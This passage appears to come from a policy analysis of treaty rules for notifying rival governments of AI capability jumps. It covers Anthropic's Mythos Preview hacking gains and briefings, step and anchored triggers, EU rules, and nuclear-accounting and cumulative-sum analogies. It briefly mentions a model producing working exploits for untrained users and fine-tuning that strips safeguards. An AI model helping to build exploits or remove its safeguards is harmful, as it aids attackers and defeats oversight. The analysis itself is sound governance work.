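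One rule in the policy did apply to Mythos Preview, and it was a relative one. It required Anthropic to publish a risk analysis when it released a "significantly more capable" model. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview met this test. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that the company missed the deadline. Partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement, so that claim depends largely on whether their access counted as a public release. A treaty with a similar rule would have to settle in advance whether such access counts.

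OpenAI's framework did have a level that might have applied, since a model that finds and exploits flaws in widely used software would probably count as High. It is harder to judge whether Mythos Preview would also have been Critical, because that level requires success against many hardened systems. But reaching High would have triggered only one notification, so if a company's previous model was already High, a large jump would go unreported until a model reached Critical.

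The time-left formula can't be used in a domain with no fixed danger level, because it subtracts the current level from that one. Persuasion is in much the same position as hacking was at Anthropic. OpenAI removed it from its framework in 2025, and Anthropic wrote that year that it did not understand persuasion well enough to include it in its commitments. A relative trigger needs only an earlier measurement for comparison, so it could cover such a domain without agreement on what level is dangerous. But someone must already be testing for the capability. AISI could recognise the jump in hacking because it had tracked models' cyber skills since 2023.

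### Who warned which governments

Anthropic warned the US government about its unreleased model before announcing it publicly, though no fixed level required it to. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported on 29 March that the company was privately telling top officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. Fortune (2026), citing Axios, dated the warnings to at least a month before 10 April. Anthropic had begun using an early version of the model internally on 24 February, so if Fortune is right, officials were warned within about two weeks. If only the Axios date is reliable, the warning may have taken almost five weeks.

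Nextgov's *Anthropic’s Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026) cites an Anthropic official who said the briefings covered the model's full offensive and defensive abilities and took place before anyone outside the company received it. The agencies briefed included the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American infrastructure, and the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, later confirmed that the company had briefed the Trump administration because "the government has to know about this stuff", according to Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026).

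Anthropic gave these warnings because it judged that capability had risen sharply and that attacks would follow. That judgement seems to have been sound, but the company made it, and decided whom to tell, on its own. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon at the time, and an official would not tell Axios whether the company had briefed the Pentagon. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that the most striking thing about the episode was how much depended on a few private actors who don't answer to the public.

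Government agencies that heard about the model could not always examine it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that CISA still had no access two weeks after the announcement, although some other agencies were using the model. The British government did have its own measurements, because AISI had tested Mythos Preview before its deployment.

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns* reports that European Union officials met Anthropic later, on 15 April, eight days after the announcement. The European Commission then asked for access for weeks without getting it, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. On 1 June, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency was about to become the first EU body with access.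 Europe and the United States needed to patch the same software, so the difference in timing had little to do with who was at risk.

None of these accounts mentions the US government passing a warning to China. The two countries had not yet agreed on an incident channel, and Anthropic had presented the model as another reason for the United States and its allies to keep a decisive lead in AI. China could still learn about the model from the press, including an Axios report on a leaked draft in which Anthropic called the model far ahead of any other in cyber capabilities. If a developer had kept its results secret, other governments would have had no such reports to learn from.

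### Gains from near zero

A sceptic could reply that when a model's score starts near zero, gradual improvement can often produce a large jump. If a task has ten steps that must all succeed, a model that gets each step right 60% of the time completes it about 0.6% of the time. At 90% per step it completes the task 35% of the time, and at 95% about 60%. That last gain of five percentage points per step raises the score by 25 points. Earlier improvements barely show because the score stays near zero until the model is fairly reliable at each step.

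Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which players must work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments, are a good example of such a rise. People can solve all of the environments. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the best AI model scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. The foundation then reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September. The first rise was sixtyfold and the second only about twofold, although they were nearly equal in percentage points, at 30 and 33.

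The September result also depended heavily on the test set-up. The 62.7% comes from the standard software that the foundation uses to compare models. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with software that used features OpenAI designed for managing what the model keeps in view. More than half of the 70-point rise from July's 30% to September's 99.9% therefore came from the change of software. Solving puzzles also isn't dangerous in itself, so an emergency notification about ARC-AGI-3 would have been a false alarm.

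The objection is weaker for hacking. An attack is also a chain of steps, but completing the chain harms the victim even if the attacker's underlying skill grew gradually. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.6 had a near-zero success rate at developing exploits by itself. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic engineers with no formal security training could ask for a way to take over a machine remotely and find a working exploit the next morning. That gain also started from near zero, but it gave people a rare skill they had lacked. Whether a rise matters therefore depends on what the model can do at the new score that it couldn't do at the old one, and the starting score alone can't settle that.

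### Jumps that may not continue

The other common objection is that a single jump does not establish a trend. In the worked example, whether the jump is isolated or starts a trend makes the difference between 4.5 years and 1.5. AISI found that both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had clearly exceeded its earlier estimates of how fast models' cyber skills were growing, but it could not tell whether this was an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. Anthropic was similarly unsure whether the faster general progress it had measured with Mythos Preview would last.

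The July jump on ARC-AGI-3 continued, and a government that had dismissed it as a one-off would have been proved wrong within six weeks. This single case, chosen partly because it is so dramatic, can't show how often jumps continue, but it is evidence against assuming that they won't.

Waiting for proof can also take longer than the events themselves. On the day of the Mythos announcement, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, said he expected other companies to release models with similar powers in six to 18 months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). By May, GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview's April result on The Last Ones. The two models may differ on other tests, but on this one even six months was too long an estimate.

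### Asking before raising an alarm

Both objections are good reasons not to treat every jump as an emergency, but much weaker reasons to ignore one. A jump can justify an inquiry, in which one government asks the other what happened, even when the evidence is too weak to justify an alarm. A notification rule can impose a lighter duty for jumps than for emergencies. If a jump turns out to mean little, the two governments have lost some staff time.

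An inquiry into ARC-AGI-3 could have ended quickly, once officials knew about the two kinds of test software and had found no matching rise in a dangerous skill. An inquiry into Mythos Preview would have had more to investigate, such as whether the gains appeared on real software as well as in simulations, how soon rivals might catch up, and what had caused the gains. The cause affects how quickly further gains might follow. If AI systems were already doing much of the research, each model might help build the next one faster, whereas a single human discovery might give one large gain and no more.

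Anthropic looked into this last question itself, interviewed the people involved, and concluded that the gains it could identify came from human research, without significant help from the AI models of the time. It called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least support in public, because the details of the advance were sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more detail than it published. Two rival governments would have the same problem, since an honest answer about what caused a jump could help the other side reproduce it. They would have to find reviewers whom both trust with such details, or accept answers they can't check.

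## Triggers on the size of a step, and how small steps pass them

Before two governments can inquire into a jump, they need a rule for what counts as one. A step trigger fires when the gain over the baseline reaches a set difference, d, or a set ratio, r:

new − baseline ≥ d, or new ÷ baseline ≥ r

The invented record of models A to H used a difference of 15 points, and Anthropic's 2025 policy used a ratio of four. Neither number means much by itself, because the same improvement can look large or small depending on the scale and on which model is used for comparison.

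### One gain on several scales

Suppose a model completes 90% of a set of hacking tasks and its successor completes 95%. The gain is five percentage points, but the failure rate has halved and the odds of success (successes per failure) have more than doubled, from 9 to 19. This step would not trigger a notification under a rule that requires a ten-point gain, but it would under a rule that requires the odds to double.

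| Success rate | Gain in points | Success rate multiplied by | Failure rate divided by | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 2 | 2.00 | 1.02 | 2.04 |
| 50% to 55% | 5 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.22 |
| 90% to 95% | 5 | 1.06 | 2.00 | 2.11 |
| 98% to 99% | 1 | 1.01 | 2.00 | 2.02 |

The best scale depends on how someone would use the model. If an attacker can fail without consequence, the success rate matters most, because going from 2% to 4% cuts the expected number of attempts from 50 to 25. If an attack needs a long chain of steps to work, the failure rate matters more. In the earlier ten-step example, going from 90% to 95% success per step raised the completion rate from 35% to 60%. The change in odds, shown in the last column, reflects both kinds of gain because it is the product of the previous two columns.

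Near the ends of the scale, though, a small change in score changes the odds a lot. On a test of 100 tasks, going from 98% to 99% means solving one more task, which could easily be luck. A rule based on odds would need a long test or a minimum number of additional tasks solved.

For quantities that tend to multiply, such as METR's time horizon or effective compute, a ratio is usually the better choice.

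A step trigger is also noisier than a fixed-level trigger on the same test, because it compares two measurements, each with its own error. If each score has a margin of error of four points and the errors are independent, the difference between them has a margin of about 5.7 points. A developer could also try to avoid a notification by working harder to get a high score from the old model than from the new one, which would make the step look smaller. Running both models on the same test, at the same time and with the same effort, would remove much of this problem if the developer has kept the old model.

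### Four baselines

The simplest baseline is the previous model. It is easy to identify, and the comparison isolates what the latest round of work achieved. But the baseline changes with every release, so the comparison doesn't count earlier gains.

Using the last fully assessed model as the baseline avoids this. The baseline changes only when the developer completes another full assessment, so small gains made between assessments add up in the comparison.

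A third option is to compare a new model with the best one already reported to the other government. This would avoid a false alarm when a company assesses a weak model after a strong one. Suppose the company has assessed and reported a model at level 9, and then assesses a small model at level 2. A new model at 8.5 is more than four times as capable as the small one, so a 4x trigger based on the last assessed model would fire, although the other government already knows about a stronger model.

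The fourth option is a fixed anchor, such as the best model of 2023. This turns the step trigger into a fixed-level trigger. If the anchor is at 1, "four times the anchor" is a level of 4, and every new model at or above that level sets off the trigger, even if earlier models already have.

An example shows how much the choice matters. A company starts from a model it has fully assessed, then builds four more, each with three times the effective compute of the one before. The trigger fires at a gain of 4x or more.

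| Model | Effective compute | Against the previous model | Against the last assessed model | Against the starting model, never reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | – | – | – |
| First | 3 | 3x | 3x | 3x |
| Second | 9 | 3x | **9x, fires** | **9x, fires** |
| Third | 27 | 3x | 3x | **27x, fires** |
| Fourth | 81 | 3x | **9x, fires** | **81x, fires** |

With the previous model as the baseline, effective compute grows 81-fold without the other government receiving a notice. With the last assessed model as the baseline, the trigger fires at the second model, when total growth reaches 9x. The company then assesses that model, which becomes the new baseline, and the trigger fires again at the fourth model. With the fixed anchor, the trigger also fires at the second model, but it then fires at every later model, so the other government can no longer tell from a notice whether a step was large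 or small.

The parties also have to decide which earlier models a new model is compared with. If the baseline is the same company's earlier models, a company that jumps from far behind to the frontier will set off the trigger. If the baseline is the best model anyone has reported, the same jump may go unreported, because the new model only matches what others already have. A government would probably want to know that a rival country's laboratory had caught up, which favours a separate baseline for each company, or at least for each country.

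The EU's AI Act takes the industry-wide approach but avoids that gap. It covers models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so a model can qualify without surpassing them. This standard rises as the most advanced models improve. To make it workable, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. According to guidelines from the European Commission (2025), the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition or learning that it will, which can be before training ends. The developer can then argue that the model does not match the most advanced ones. In practice, the moving definition therefore relies on a fixed number, which the Commission can adjust.

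### Anthropic's 4x gate and its replacement

Anthropic's 2025 policy used the 4x gate to decide which models were "notably more capable" and therefore needed a full assessment. The company didn't have to notify anyone when a model passed the gate, but a treaty could use the same design to require notification.

Under Anthropic's definition, a new model showed a fourfold gain in effective compute if it did as well on relevant tasks as the baseline would have done with four times the training computation. To apply this, a developer works out how test performance rises with computation, then finds the amount of computation that corresponds to the new model's results. Anthropic planned to track this during pretraining, the main training phase, on data from fields such as coding and science. It described the best method as an open research question and said it might switch to another measure.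 Outsiders could hardly check the result without the company's data on how performance scales.

Below 4x, the policy required no further testing unless the Responsible Scaling Officer asked for it. A model at 3.9x could therefore go ahead after only preliminary tests. If the danger level were at 3x the last assessed model, the new model could cross it without a full assessment. A step trigger is safe only if the last assessed model is further from the danger level than the size of the step. The policy partly allowed for this by letting the officer restrict training just below a threshold.

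The six-month calendar clause covered improvements made after training. Developers can improve a finished model substantially with better prompts, or with software that lets it work as an agent. Anthropic used a fixed interval because it had no metric for estimating these gains precisely. The interval was three months until October 2024, when Anthropic doubled it because the shorter cycle led teams to put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones and better methods.

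A calendar clause limits how long gains can build up, but not how large they become. In six months, capability grows 2.8-fold if it doubles every four months and eightfold if it doubles every two. An interval that seems cautious when the parties sign an agreement may be far too long two years later if progress speeds up.

Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic decides for itself, without a numerical threshold, whether a released model is "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has already analysed in public. This test covers gains from any source, including those the old metric missed, and comparing with all analysed models prevents a weak model from lowering the baseline. But nobody outside the company can say whether a threefold gain is significant. For released models, the regular risk reports serve the same purpose as the old calendar clause.

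The baseline in this version could also rise with every release, as it does under a previous-model rule. A system card counts as a public analysis if it covers the relevant risks, and Anthropic publishes one with each new model. That does little harm in Anthropic's policy, since the purpose is to get an analysis published. In a treaty with the same wording, each system card could reset the baseline without the other government receiving a notification.

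### The EU's test for a model that is no riskier

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, starts from a full set of duties and relaxes some of them for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. If a model qualifies for every risk its developer has identified, the developer doesn't have to send the EU's AI Office an updated report on the model every six months, publish a summary of that report, or use independent outside evaluators.

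The code's appendix, in the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets these conditions for each risk:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm.
- On light-weight benchmarks of general and risk-specific capabilities, all of the new model's scores are at or below those of the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
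- The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk is higher.

The code also calls for a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and gaps in the developer's knowledge of the reference model.

Requiring every score to stay at or below the reference is strict. Suppose two models are equally capable and chance alone decides which one scores higher on each of ten independent benchmarks. The new model would stay at or below the old one on all ten only about one time in 1,000, so whether a model passes depends almost entirely on how evaluators interpret "negligible" and "minor". A strict test is defensible here because failing it only means that the normal duties apply.

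The rules for choosing a reference model matter even more, because they determine whether small increases can add up. A reference model must either have passed the full risk assessment, with a report to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the code came out in July 2025. The developer must also know the model well and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

If a model that qualified by comparison could serve as the reference for the next one, and evaluators disregarded a two-point gain each time, ten models in a row could gain 20 points without the normal duties ever applying. The most natural reading of the code rules this out for newer models, because a model that skipped parts of the assessment hasn't completed it. But the appendix doesn't mention such chains explicitly, and a treaty should explicitly ban them.

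A mistake in a baseline also affects every comparison made with it. If a reference model turns out to be dangerous, the models that qualified by comparison with it are in doubt too. The code gives the developer six months to find another suitable reference or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. Six months is slow for an emergency rule, but the same principle should apply, and a state that withdraws or corrects a baseline should recheck every model it had measured against it.

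### The one-third rule for modified models

Under EU rules, a company that modifies someone else's AI model can take on duties as the provider of a new model. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that this happens when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which the Commission judges case by case. The Commission generally presumes such a change if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

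*EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*, by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, describes an earlier draft with a fixed threshold of about 3 × 10^21 operations, whatever the size of the original model. In the final version, the threshold scales with the computation the original developer used. If a modifier does not know that figure, the threshold falls back to a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for others, according to the law firm Freshfields.

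The two versions can set very different limits. If the original model took 3 × 10^26 operations, a company that knows this can use up to 10^26 before the presumption applies. For a company that doesn't know the figure and can't estimate it, the limit is about 3.3 × 10^24, a thirtieth as much. A similar fallback would be useful in a notification rule, since a new company's first model has no predecessor to compare it with.

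The size of this step reflects the burden on business more than any estimate of danger. The European Commission's *General FAQ* calls the threshold high and says that most fine-tuning and adaptation will fall below it, so that developers can build on existing models without excessive regulation. Computation is also a poor guide to how dangerous a modification is. Anthropic's 2025 policy says that fine-tuning can probably remove a model's safeguards easily. A company could do that with a tiny fraction of the original computation, so only the case-by-case test could catch it.

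Small modifications can also accumulate. If three companies in turn each add 30% of the original computation, they add 90% in total, but no single company adds as much as a third. A regulator would notice only if it added up all three modifications.

The one-third rule doesn't apply to the original developer. The Commission's guidelines treat everything the developer does to a model after the main training run, before or after release, as part of the same model's life. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that this includes fine-tuning for a specialised purpose. A developer could use more compute on improving its model than on the original run and still have only one model under the Act.

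This makes sense in a law whose duties continue for as long as the model is in use, but it would leave a serious gap in a treaty that compares each new model with the last one. The newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview, which completed AISI's simulated network attack twice as often as the April version, might not have counted as a new model. The code of practice avoids the gap by requiring an updated report when a model's capabilities change materially, for example through more training, new tools or more computation while it runs. A developer that makes such a change deliberately must finish the updated report before releasing the changed version. A notification rule could likewise apply to any version of a model that someone can use, whatever its name.

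### Splitting a gain

With the previous model as the baseline, a developer can avoid a step trigger by releasing one gain in several parts. If the total gain is G and the trigger fires at r, then n equal steps stay below the trigger when

G^(1/n) < r

A developer can stay under a 4x trigger while making an 81-fold gain by taking four steps of 3x each. Three steps would be too few, since each would be about 4.3x. On a points scale, the developer divides the total gain by the number of steps instead of taking a root. With a 15-point trigger, a gain of 33 points needs three releases of 11 points each.

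Splitting a large step into smaller ones would take little effort. Developers save checkpoints throughout training, so a company that already has the 81x model could release versions at 3x, 9x and 27x over a few weeks. It could also release the finished model with tight limits on its tools or thinking time, then relax those limits in stages. If every saved checkpoint counted as a model and the baseline moved with each one, the trigger would almost never fire, because training rarely produces a large gain between neighbouring checkpoints.

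A company can avoid the trigger without intending to. Suppose its effective compute grows ninefold a year. With one release a year, each model is a 9x step and sets off the trigger. If the company switches to two releases a year for commercial reasons, each step is 3x and the notifications stop, although progress is just as fast. Notification then depends on marketing decisions as well as capability, and investigators would struggle to tell whether a company was releasing models more often for commercial reasons or to avoid the trigger.

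An anchored baseline solves most of this problem, because the newest model is compared with the anchor however many versions lie between them. But the parties have to be careful about what resets the baseline. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a full assessment reset it. A treaty that copied this rule could let a developer voluntarily assess its model at 3.9x, just below the trigger, and start again from the new level. After another 3.9x gain, capability would be about 15 times its original level, and no notification would have been sent.

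The calendar clause can cause the same problem by accident. Suppose a company gains 3x every six months and carries out a full assessment each time because the calendar requires it. Each assessment resets the baseline, so the 4x trigger never fires, even though the company reaches 81x after two years. This would not matter for Anthropic's gate, which was only meant to produce a full assessment. Under a treaty, though, the assessments might never leave the company, so either the developer's government must pass on each result, or only a notification should reset the baseline.

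The calendar clause is still worth having. It catches improvements that the chosen metric doesn't register, and it covers a developer that stays just under the trigger for years. With an anchored baseline, gains of 1.5x and then 2x leave a model at 3x, and without a calendar clause the other government might not hear about it unless there was another gain. A scheduled report would at least give it the current level. (Statisticians have other ways of detecting slow accumulation, such as cumulative-sum tests.)

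The timing of comparisons matters as well as the baseline. A developer that compares models only at release can keep an 81x model in its laboratory for months without setting off the trigger. The EU code asks developers to run lighter tests throughout a model's life, at trigger points they choose and justify, which can depend on elapsed time, training computation or how many people have access. A treaty could require comparisons at similar points during training, but it would have to specify them, because developers choosing their own could leave long gaps.

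### What a step trigger can cover

A step trigger does not require parties to agree on a danger level, so it should be easier to negotiate than a fixed-level trigger, and it could operate while they still disagree about the level.

A trigger based on changes may also reveal less. A notice that a model has reached a particular level shows the other government how capable it is, while a notice that a model is at least four times above the last reported one reveals the size of the change but not the starting point. A government that learns the level once can still work out rough lower limits from later notices. Even so, a state that refuses to disclose its scores might accept this kind of trigger.

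More broadly, a general test can detect progress in fields that nobody has listed as dangerous. The EU code relies on this when it requires a "similarly safe" model to show no meaningful gain on either general benchmarks or tests for the specific risk. A meaningful gain on general benchmarks would justify an inquiry rather than an alarm.

Developers that follow the code must also tell the AI Office about material changes in the risk landscape, even if no model has crossed a danger level. Samwald and colleagues' examples include scaling laws that suggest new ways to improve models, new model designs that materially advance the state of the art in efficiency or capability, and training methods that make it much easier to spread a training run over many sites. All of these concern the causes of future jumps, so a report could arrive before any model's score has risen. A rival government would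 value this kind of warning highly, but it would be the hardest kind to obtain, because describing a better training method comes close to explaining how to use it.

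## Detecting gains that build up slowly

An anchored baseline is one way to stop small steps from adding up unreported. Nuclear inspectors have long looked for plutonium that leaves a plant a little at a time, and factory engineers look for machines that drift slowly out of adjustment. Both fields have methods for separating slow change from measurement error. These methods need some care when applied to AI, because they were designed to detect change where none is expected, and everyone expects AI capability to grow.

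### Small losses of plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that no material goes into weapons. It defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, which is 8 kg for plutonium. Someone could remove a significant quantity in a single action (an abrupt diversion) or in many small amounts over one accounting period (a protracted diversion).

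A bomb's worth of plutonium can be diverted all at once or gradually, but the deadlines for detecting the two differ. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) gives them as one month after an abrupt diversion of unirradiated plutonium and one year after the start of a gradual one.

Inspectors check for missing material much as auditors check for missing money. At the end of each period they calculate the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

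MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

If a plant starts with 100 kg of nuclear material, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg, it should have 110 kg left. If a measurement finds 108 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 2 kg. Plants that handle powders and liquids almost never have a MUF of exactly zero, because measurements are imprecise and some material sticks to the equipment. Inspectors therefore need a limit above which a shortfall is too large to attribute to error.

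Testing each period separately can miss a steady loss. Suppose a nuclear plant checks its material accounts monthly, the measurement error has a standard deviation of 3 kg, and the alarm goes off at a measured shortfall of 9 kg. A thief who takes 2 kg a month will have 24 kg after a year, enough for three bombs. The chance of setting off the alarm is about 1% in any one month, and about 11% over the year if the monthly errors are independent.

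Adding up the monthly figures makes the loss easier to see. One month's closing stock is the next month's opening stock, so an error in measuring it makes the material unaccounted for (MUF) too large in one month and too small in the other, and these errors cancel in the total. Errors in measuring what enters and leaves the plant don't cancel in this way.

At a big plant, even the annual total can be too imprecise. The IAEA's expert advisers recommended at least a 90 to 95% chance of detecting a diversion, with false alarms less than 5% of the time. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, gives the formula for the smallest loss that accounting can detect with 95% confidence and a 5% false-alarm rate:

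smallest detectable loss = 3.29 × relative measurement error × throughput

The 3.29 is twice 1.645, the number of standard deviations that leaves 5% in one tail of a normal distribution. One 1.645 limits false alarms to 5%, and the other limits misses to 5%. For a reprocessing plant that handles 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, a 1% error is about 75 kg of plutonium, so the smallest detectable loss is 246 kg, or more than 30 significant quantities.

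The IAEA once dealt with this by setting a goal based on what its measurements could detect. Kuperman and colleagues object that doing so lowered the standard to fit the method. States negotiating a step trigger for AI could make the same mistake if they chose a large step only because their tests couldn't reliably measure a smaller one.

More frequent balances would help, and one study found that weekly inventories could reveal the abrupt loss of 8 kg. But a full inventory of a large plant takes about a week, so weekly inventories would leave little time for anything else. Lowering the alarm limit would produce more false alarms, and according to Kuperman and colleagues, operators who get too many may start to ignore them or even switch off the detection system.

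### The Tokai fuel plant

The Plutonium Fuel Production Facility at Tokai, Japan, opened in October 1988. Its workers handled plutonium powder in 17 glove boxes, which are sealed chambers with built-in gloves. Some of the powder stuck to the equipment, and a 1990 inspection found about 20 kg of it there, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan Seeks To Dispel Any Notion Of Plutonium Discrepancy*. Lyman writes that the plant's material unaccounted for (MUF) had reached about 69 kg by 1994. The Independent's *Japan's missing plutonium* put it at 70 kg.

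An increase of 49 kg over four years is about 1 kg a month. At that rate, a monthly test with a limit of 8 kg would never have triggered an alert, even though enough for another bomb built up roughly every eight months.

Engineers and inspectors noticed the build-up soon after the plant opened, and American and Japanese specialists designed an instrument to measure the plutonium inside the glove boxes. Its overall uncertainty was about 15%, or more than 10 kg out of 69 kg. So even if all the missing plutonium was probably inside the boxes, the IAEA could not rule out with 95% confidence that someone had taken 8 kg.

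The IAEA wanted the operator to cut open the boxes and measure the plutonium directly. The operator resisted until May 1994, when the Nuclear Control Institute, a campaign group in Washington, made the discrepancy public. The operator then agreed to shut down the plant and clean it out. In November 1996, after spending $100 million, it announced that the MUF was below 10 kg. Even prominent critics of Japan's nuclear programme had doubted that any plutonium had left the plant, but one told The Christian Science Monitor that other countries could still suspect a diversion.

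The running total of unaccounted-for plutonium had grown visibly for years, but apparently no rule required the operator to open the glove boxes when it reached a certain size. An anchored total for AI would need a rule from the start that requires an investigation at a set size. It would also need a way to establish the cause, since the total is the same whether the plutonium is stuck in a glove box or on its way to a weapon.

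A leak at Thorp, a reprocessing plant in the north of England, shows that accounting can also find a real loss, though not always quickly. A broken pipe released liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium into the plant. Lyman reports that the first sign of trouble came from the plutonium accounting department, after several safety indicators had malfunctioned. By then the leak had lasted eight months.

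### The cumulative-sum test

Factories have a faster way of turning a running total into an alarm. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up how far each reading lies above its expected value, minus a small allowance:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

Here x(t) is the latest reading's distance above the expected value, measured in standard deviations. The allowance k stops ordinary noise from building up, and engineers usually set it at half the shift they want to detect. The sum S starts at zero and can't fall below it. The alarm goes off when S exceeds a limit, h.

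The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* runs the test on simulated readings with an expected value of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. After the seventh reading, the true average rises by about 1.3 standard deviations. The test uses k = 0.5 and h = 5. (The figures below are rounded.)

| Reading | Value | x | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.2 | −1.96 | 0 |
| 2 | 56.2 | 1.24 | 0.74 |
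| 3 | 51.2 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 60.7 | 2.14 | 2.13 |
| 5 | 45.2 | −0.95 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 49.8 | −0.03 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 52.5 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 59.8 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 59.5 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 59.3 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 55.7 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 57.2 | 1.43 | **5.91, alarm** |

The usual alternative is a 3-sigma test, which checks each reading separately and fires only if one is more than three standard deviations from the expected value. In this series, no reading is above 65 or below 35, so the test never fires. The highest reading, 60.7, comes before the true average changes. The cumulative sum fires at the fifth reading after the change because the readings stay high.

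The floor at zero matters because a slow period could otherwise hide a later rise. *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts* (Maghsoodloo, 2013) gives an example with 35 hourly readings, a target of 12 and no floor. After a long run of mostly low readings, the sum is about −8. The last five readings are between 13.5 and 15.5, but they raise the sum only to about 4, far below the alarm limit. With a floor at zero, k = 0.5 and h = 5, the alarm would go off at the last reading. In an AI agreement, the floor would stop a developer's slow year from offsetting rapid progress the year after.

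### How quickly the two tests respond

Statisticians compare such tests by their average run length, the average number of readings before an alarm. It should be long when nothing has changed, since any alarm is then false, and short after a real change. The figures in *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* are for tests that look for both rises and falls, again with k = 0.5 and h = 5.

| Shift in the true average | 3-sigma test | Cumulative sum |
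|---|---|---|
| None (every alarm is false) | 370 readings | 465 readings |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 155 | 38 |
| 1 standard deviation | 44 | 10 |
| 2 standard deviations | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 standard deviations | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The cumulative sum detects a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast as the 3-sigma test and gives fewer false alarms. A notification rule would test only for rises, which roughly doubles the interval between false alarms, to about 740 readings for the 3-sigma test and 930 for the cumulative sum.

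The advantage also appears in real data. *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) applies a modified cumulative sum to records of escalator faults and repairs. The sum exceeds its limit by the 16th observation, even with the limit set so high that false alarms would be about 3,000 observations apart. A single-reading test detects no change, even with a limit that allows a false alarm every 50 observations. The comparison may favor the modified test because the paper introduces it, but the result is consistent with the textbook figures.

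The 3-sigma test detects a shift of three standard deviations slightly faster than a cumulative sum does, so engineers often run both. A step trigger for AI serves much the same purpose as the 3-sigma test in a factory, so a cumulative sum would supplement it rather than replace it.

### Progress at the expected pace

Before using a cumulative sum for AI, the parties have to choose the expected value. In a factory the expected value normally stays the same, and in nuclear accounting the expected loss is close to zero, but AI capability normally grows. If the parties subtract the expected growth from each gain, the cumulative sum detects only progress that is faster than expected. If capability climbs towards the danger level at exactly the expected pace, the sum doesn't increase and the alarm never goes off.

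The earlier example, with a danger level of 100, a best model at 40 and expected growth of 10 points a year, illustrates this. Suppose the parties measure capability once a year, the standard deviation of a yearly gain is 3 points, and they use k = 0.5 and h = 3. They also have an anchored trigger that fires when the total gain since the last notification reaches 20 points. Without random noise, the three triggers would fire as follows.

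| Actual growth | Cumulative sum against expected growth | Anchored total of 20 points | Fixed level of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points a year | never | years 4, 8 and 12 | year 12 |
| 10 points a year, as expected | never | years 2, 4 and 6 | year 6 |
| 16 points a year | first in year 3 | years 2 and 4 | year 4 |

In the last row, the cumulative sum gives a year's warning that the model will reach the danger level early. (With h = 5, it would fire only in year 4, when the model crosses the level anyway.) In the other two rows it gives no warning, although the models end up just as dangerous. Detecting those gains requires an anchored total or a fixed level.

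Tokai had a version of this problem. Officials designing the plant estimated that about 1.5 kg of plutonium would stick in each glove box, or roughly 25 kg across all 17. The 1990 inspection found 20 kg, which was less than expected. A test that counted only unexpected losses would not have raised an alarm, even though 20 kg is two and a half times what the IAEA considers enough for a bomb.

A government can need a warning even about progress that everyone predicted. A prediction is only useful to a government that knows where the other country's models started and how fast they are improving, and a secretive laboratory withholds that information. A government may also be unprepared for a predicted danger, and a notice that the models are improving as predicted may then be the last one that arrives in time for it to act.

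If the parties set expected growth to zero, x would measure the whole gain and the gap would disappear. But S would then be little more than the total gain minus the allowance, so the parties might as well use an anchored total, which is easier to explain and check. A cumulative sum against expected growth is more useful for showing that a forecast is wrong, and to use it that way, the parties must not quietly raise expected growth after every fast year.

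### Few, irregular and noisy model releases

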